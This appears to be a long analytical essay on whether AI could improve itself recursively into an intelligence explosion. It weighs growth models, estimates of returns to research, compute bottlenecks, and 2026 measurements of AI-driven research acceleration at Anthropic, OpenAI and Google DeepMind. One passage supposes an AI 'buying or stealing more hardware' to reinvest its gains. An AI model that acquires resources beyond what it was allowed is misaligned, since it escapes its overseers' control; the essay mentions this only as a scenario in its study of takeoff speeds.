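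Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

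Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from two earlier successes. He seems to have meant the first living things and the human brain, and he ruled out farming and industry. His answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round, together with the advantage each win gives in winning again. Engelbart's tools improved only part of his team's work. If a tool makes a fifth of the work instantaneous, the team becomes 25% faster but needs a different tool to speed up further, and its members' brains stay the same.

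Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant, and he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He accepted that life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form. Farming and industry spread more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking from one group to another. If information leaks between AI systems in the same way, one system's discoveries will soon help its competitors. That would prevent a single seed AI from getting far ahead, but it wouldn't slow overall progress and might speed it up.

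### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

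Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. By this rule a million units of work buy 20 units of improvement (using logarithms to base 2). Investing those 20 as well adds only about 0.00003.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI makes it grow faster. No single AI contributes more than a small share. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double every one to twelve months.
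- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One AI reinvests its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more hardware.

Fermi's reactor also shows why the time per round matters. It ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. For a seed AI, one round might take a few minutes if it edits its tools, or several months if it trains a successor.

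Yudkowsky argued for an explosion by pointing out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By current dates, the second step took somewhat less time than the first. He answered Hanson's evidence from economic history by noting that people invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use the profits to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected it to grow much faster than any human economy.

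The fossil record suggests that the later steps in the evolution of human intelligence were not vastly harder than the earlier ones. But Yudkowsky called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution did not become more effective as brains grew, so the record contains no example of intelligence improving the process that produces it. Someone who shares Hanson's view could add that much of our advantage over other apes comes from culture, which is a social process. Yudkowsky's point that an economy can't reinvest in brains is stronger. It shows that past growth rates set no upper limit for AI, but not how large the returns would be.

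### A growth model with definite units

Economists have a standard model that makes Finney's comparison precise. Let A be software efficiency, measured by how much research an AI can do with a fixed amount of computation, and let R be research effort. Then A grows at the rate

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The number λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

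If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β), which rises only if λ exceeds β (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). This is the same as requiring the returns to research, r = λ/β, to exceed 1, where r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

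The next table takes β as 1 and supposes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | 2.30 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Tenth doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
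| First 20 doublings together | 50 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |

Improvement gets harder in every column. Even when λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much work as the last, and it takes less time only because the AI can now do twice as much work in a day. An explosion can therefore happen even if each improvement makes the next one harder, as long as the difficulty rises more slowly than the AI's ability to deal with it. Finney's gain was meant to capture this condition.

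In the left-hand column, returns are below 1, so progress keeps slowing down, but the software still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in ten years.

Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so economists usually take λ to be at most 1. The returns, r, can still exceed 1 if β is small. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, as in the right-hand column. The acceleration is gentler, though, because each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

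### Why no process doubles forever

With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the time for an endless series of doublings adds up to

1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

times the first, or a little under four years. No real process could follow this to the end. After 50 doublings the software would be 10¹⁵ times as efficient, and the next doubling would take about four hours. Any given task needs some minimum amount of computation, even if nobody can prove what it is, so β has to rise as the software approaches that limit. Research also has steps that can't overlap. If an experiment takes a week, nobody can use its result to plan another one the same afternoon.

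*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines this second limit. In the standard model, adding enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Trammell therefore limits how much research effort can be useful at one time, and lets better tools raise that limit.

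If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies, because hardly anyone has studied the question. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

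### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers estimate how many rating points each change gains. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and compares it with the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gives an estimate for r of 0.83, slightly below the threshold.

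For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the median estimates of r are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Returns are much lower in the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives r ≈ 0.31, so doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 24%.

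*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. But OpenAI also used ideas from outside, and if outside research grew more slowly, the true r is higher. On the other hand, Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research also needs experiments on a fixed stock of chips, all their estimates fall to about a third of their original values, which puts them below 1.

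In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one. A commenter on their post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one of their estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake a formal model for evidence.

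All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks it can perform at all). An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

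If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit research output. With Tadepalli's figure for how well one task can substitute for another, an unlimited supply of AI that handled 90% of the tasks would raise research output only about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so the AI does less of each.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The length of the tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns are well above 1 for capability and close to 1 for efficiency.

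| Estimate | Returns to research (r) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (Epoch AI) | 0.25 | not given |
| Stockfish (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| OpenAI's language models (Ho and Whitfill's data) | about 0.96 | large |
| AI software (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| AI capability (Tadepalli) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

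When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. It followed in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

Researchers disagree about the rate of efficiency progress. According to three sources quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. But Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Even an agreed halving time wouldn't determine r, which also depends on how fast research effort grows. If efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1 when research effort also doubles every eight months, and 0.5 when effort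 doubles every four.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself while people still do part of the work. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. It is rising, so it could reach 15% soon.

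I would put little weight on whether any of these central estimates falls just above or just below 1.

Both published ranges for AI software run from below 0.5 to above 2.5, which covers everything from rapidly slowing progress to an explosion.

### Thorstad's and Hutter's objections

In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers named the assumption behind an intelligence explosion the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe in such growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument covers the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks in particular parts of AI, and limits on resources.

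Ideas do get harder to find, but that alone doesn't bring r below 1. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same period. So r was around 5, even though each doubling took more work than the last.

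His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. AI depends on search, computation, storage and much else, and slow progress in one of them can hold back the rest. Tadepalli's model includes one such bottleneck, the tasks that only people can do, and still allows an explosion if AI takes over those tasks fast enough. An AI could also move its effort to the slowest part, but that wouldn't help if more research couldn't speed that part up.

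Another *Summary* of Thorstad's argument, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the physical limits on chips, whose smallest parts are now about ten atoms across. These limits apply to hardware, which the models of software progress already hold fixed. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing time adds a roughly constant number of rating points. Whether that counts as slow depends on the units, as it did with Finney's gain. The relevant measure for a self-improver is how much faster a more intelligent system does research. Ho and Whitfill point out that we have very little data on whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers.

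Marcus Hutter, who devised the provably fast search method of 2002, raised a different objection in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If everyone in a simulated society thinks faster at the same rate, outsiders see rapid progress, but the people inside notice nothing unusual. In the growth model with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, outsiders likewise see each doubling take 13% less time, but if the AI's gains all go into thinking faster, each doubling takes 74% longer by its own clock.

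This matters for what we call an explosion, but less for its effects, because people experience those effects in ordinary time. Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper bound, as it does under his mathematical definition. A bound would eventually end the growth, but it would prevent an explosion only if it were close to the human level, and his definition doesn't place it there.

### What an average rate can hide

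The growth model describes smooth progress, while a search with local optima alternates between breakthroughs and stalls. The two are compatible because the measured returns are averages. Epoch AI notes that for most kinds of software, the data show only an average rate over several years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Either a steady halving every nine months or a few large drops separated by long stalls would produce this figure, and the estimate of r would be the same.

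A field can also progress smoothly while each line of research within it progresses unevenly. Suppose a field has 100 independent lines of research, and each produces a breakthrough once in ten years on average, at random times. The field gets about ten breakthroughs a year, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000. A single line has a 37% chance of going ten years without one. Work on the exponent of matrix multiplication was one such uneven line, and it lowered the best known value by only about 0.005 in 34 years.

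The returns that economists measure come from thousands of groups searching in different directions, so when one gets stuck, others carry on. This is a more exact version of Hanson's remark that growth is social. A seed AI could run thousands of copies of itself, but they might all get stuck in the same place. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of AIs more varied than teams of people, though AI teams are currently much less varied.

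In the model, a local optimum would appear as a sudden fall in r, with effort still rising but efficiency staying the same. This fall may not be predictable from the earlier data. In the landscape of ten designs, the first three score 2, 4 and 7. The gains grow from 2 to 3, and a smooth curve through these scores puts the next at 11, but a hill climber that moves one place at a time never gets past 7.

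Extrapolation can miss a takeoff just as easily. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod a little further out of their reactor, the neutron level rose and levelled off, until one time it kept climbing. Fermi had predicted when this would happen because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium, but nobody understands the space of possible programs nearly that well.

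## How fast AI now speeds up its own development

The closest thing to a direct test of predictions about recursive self-improvement is a set of measurements from late 2026 of how much AI speeds up research at the companies that develop it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. The results are hard to compare, partly because AI research needs more than thinking.

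### Experiments, computing power and decisions

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) divides AI research into steps such as choosing a problem, building a benchmark, inventing a method, designing and running experiments, and analysing the errors. All of these steps take thought, but a benchmark also needs data, and an experiment needs chips and time to run. People also still make the main decisions. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

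The bottleneck argument against rapid self-improvement on a fixed set of chips is that waiting for experiments limits the speedup. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, ten of thinking and programming and ten of waiting for experiments. An AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast finishes the project in 11 weeks. Even if it did that work instantly, the experiments would still take ten weeks, so the project would go at most twice as fast.

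A fast thinker can also use its spare thinking to get by with fewer experiments, for example by analysing old results more thoroughly or catching a bug before a long run. Economists describe this kind of trade with a formula such as

speed = (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where T is the amount of thinking and C the amount of computing power, both starting at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. It is often converted into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With computing power fixed, the formula gives these speeds:

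| ρ | σ | Ten times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no limit |

The 20-week project corresponds to ρ = −1. A modest change in ρ hardly affects what ten times as much thinking achieves, but it raises the final limit from 2 to 32 or removes it. We therefore can't learn much about where the process would end from data on the early stages of automation.

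In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the computing power available for research, σ was about 2.6, so thinking could easily replace computing power. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, σ was about zero, so extra thinking would add nothing without more computing power. With so few companies, the data can't show which assumption is right.

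More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

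If the 20-week project needed 2.3 times less computing, the wait would shrink from ten weeks to just over four, and the maximum speedup would rise from 2 times to 4.6 times. That is a good reply to the simplest form of the bottleneck argument. But eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing the next experiment on a set task is easier than deciding which line of research should get a large share of a company's chips. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions, though one of them doubted that this would last.

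The amount of code researchers produce is another kind of evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic models this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

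A comment on Kwa's post shows why the result depends so much on substitution. If work other than coding used to take half of everyone's time and nothing could replace it, the company could at most double its number of projects, and would have no use for eight times as much code. So either the extra code is replacing some other work, for instance by letting people test ideas they once had to argue about, or much of it is worth less. The amount of code alone isn't enough to tell which.

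*My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, gives a much lower estimate. It puts engineering at 1.6 times its speed without AI, but AI progress at only about 1.15 times. These figures are consistent if engineering accounts for about a third of the work and the rest goes no faster.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Some algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them, but estimates of the returns to research, r, treat better algorithms and more chips as separate sources of progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated this dependence on computing power in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), starting from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations of that period in small training runs and could explain less than a tenfold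 gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total gain below a hundredfold.

Larger experiments explained most of the rest. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, grows with the amount of training computation. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to modern training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. For small models, algorithms have improved much more slowly than usually estimated.

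This matters for a self-improver in two ways. First, a search that relies on small training runs to test ideas will reject a design that does worse than its rivals in small runs but better in large ones. The search can then get stuck at a local optimum that wouldn't exist if it could run larger tests.

Scale also affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because a system that improves only its software can't count on the thousandfold increases in computing power that made past algorithms so valuable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) accepts this objection but argues that its effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which gives computing power little time to grow.

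He illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used only 10²⁵ operations to train a model with the new algorithms, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, making the new algorithms 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

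Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, and ln 2.5 is about three-quarters of ln 3.3, a correction of this size would reduce Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold for an explosion. The numbers are invented, so this shows only that even a small correction could matter when r is close to 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate the real correction.

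### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 people there. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. They compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

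The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that training computation had not started to grow faster and so could not explain the change.

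The estimate varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the data, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper. They also mention that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are hard to define and grade and make up much of AI research.

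METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The estimate rests on judgement because nobody ran the same research programme without AI.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace, since doing the thinking and programming in the 20-week project 12 times as fast would make the whole project 1.8 times as fast. But people judge their own speed-up badly. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer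 when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so its speed-up might be the same one-off gain a year later. Epoch AI also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and that it didn't appear in an index that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

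METR's view is close to this for the early part of the period, since it thought that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic was only catching up, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, whereas the rate itself should keep increasing if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI.

Spending is another possible cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster increase in training computation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff or running AI agents. When the money pays for AI agents, spending and AI are not separate causes.

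Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it changed its mind about this several times as more data came in. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say by how much.

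Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates progress. In August the company stated in a public report that AI did not yet speed up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

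On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, so the announcement does not measure a speed-up that has already happened.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The test text is code from OpenAI that the company keeps out of the training data. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of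 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91, and the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics reached about 0.76, or 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, since each further reduction normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

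The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier period included a long stall. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, only about twice the rate that METR calculated for the years before 2026.

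gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. When the company solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply all of this at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of the new models as the result of two years of research.

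OpenAI's account is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The loss record is therefore good evidence of faster progress in pretraining at OpenAI, but weak evidence of self-improvement. The acceleration looks more like a research programme leaving a local optimum than like AI steadily speeding up its own development.

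Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At a typical rise of 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress that the loss doesn't show. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the loss curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it had little held-out text.

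A broader measure of OpenAI's models shows a much smaller change. On the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's period begins six months before the loss started to fall faster, so its average may understate a recent speed-up. Even so, the sevenfold change in the loss clearly hasn't sped up general progress by anything close to seven times.

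*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for limiting AI development, partly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

### What AI agents do at OpenAI and Google

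A third approach is to look at the work that AI does inside a company. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reported how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Takes a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the table understates the progress.

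The people who developed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still credited humans with most of the key ideas, so AI has mostly done supporting work so far. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited humans with all of the key ideas. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

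OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort and people the other third, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the first answer implies that the agents increase research effort by about 27%, and the second by about 19%. These are opinions too, but they imply a far smaller effect than the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

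The agents have become a large expense. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Over a working year, the median comes to more than half a million dollars. Chips that are running agents also can't run experiments, so a company that automates its research has to divide its computing power between the two.

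Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. An agent that often fails can still save time if someone can check its work quickly, but a system that improves itself without people would have to notice its own failures, so the 80% threshold is more relevant to a seed AI than the usual 50%.

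Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

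A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He may have been using the term loosely, for any help that AI gives in building its successors. Both statements could also be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. AlphaEvolve's savings in training and data centres, for example, are real but too small to show up clearly in an index of capabilities.

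### How people read the same evidence

These results led some well-informed people to expect much faster progress. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and concluded that Claude could lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision is March 2028.

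Such extrapolations assume that the remaining work is like the work already automated. OpenAI's data cast doubt on this, since the agents' success rates differ threefold between types of task. If a few essential tasks remain difficult, they could delay the whole process, as the bottleneck argument implies.

Pachocki expects a different route to sudden progress. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one began to solve many at once. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He accepts that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. An AI that found several such ideas could improve pretraining a great deal without automating the rest of the research.

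Dwarkesh Patel also expects AI research to speed up much as mathematics did. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. But an idea about pretraining may need a large training run to test, while a proof checker can judge a mathematical idea almost at once.

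Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil forecast a longer timeline. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.
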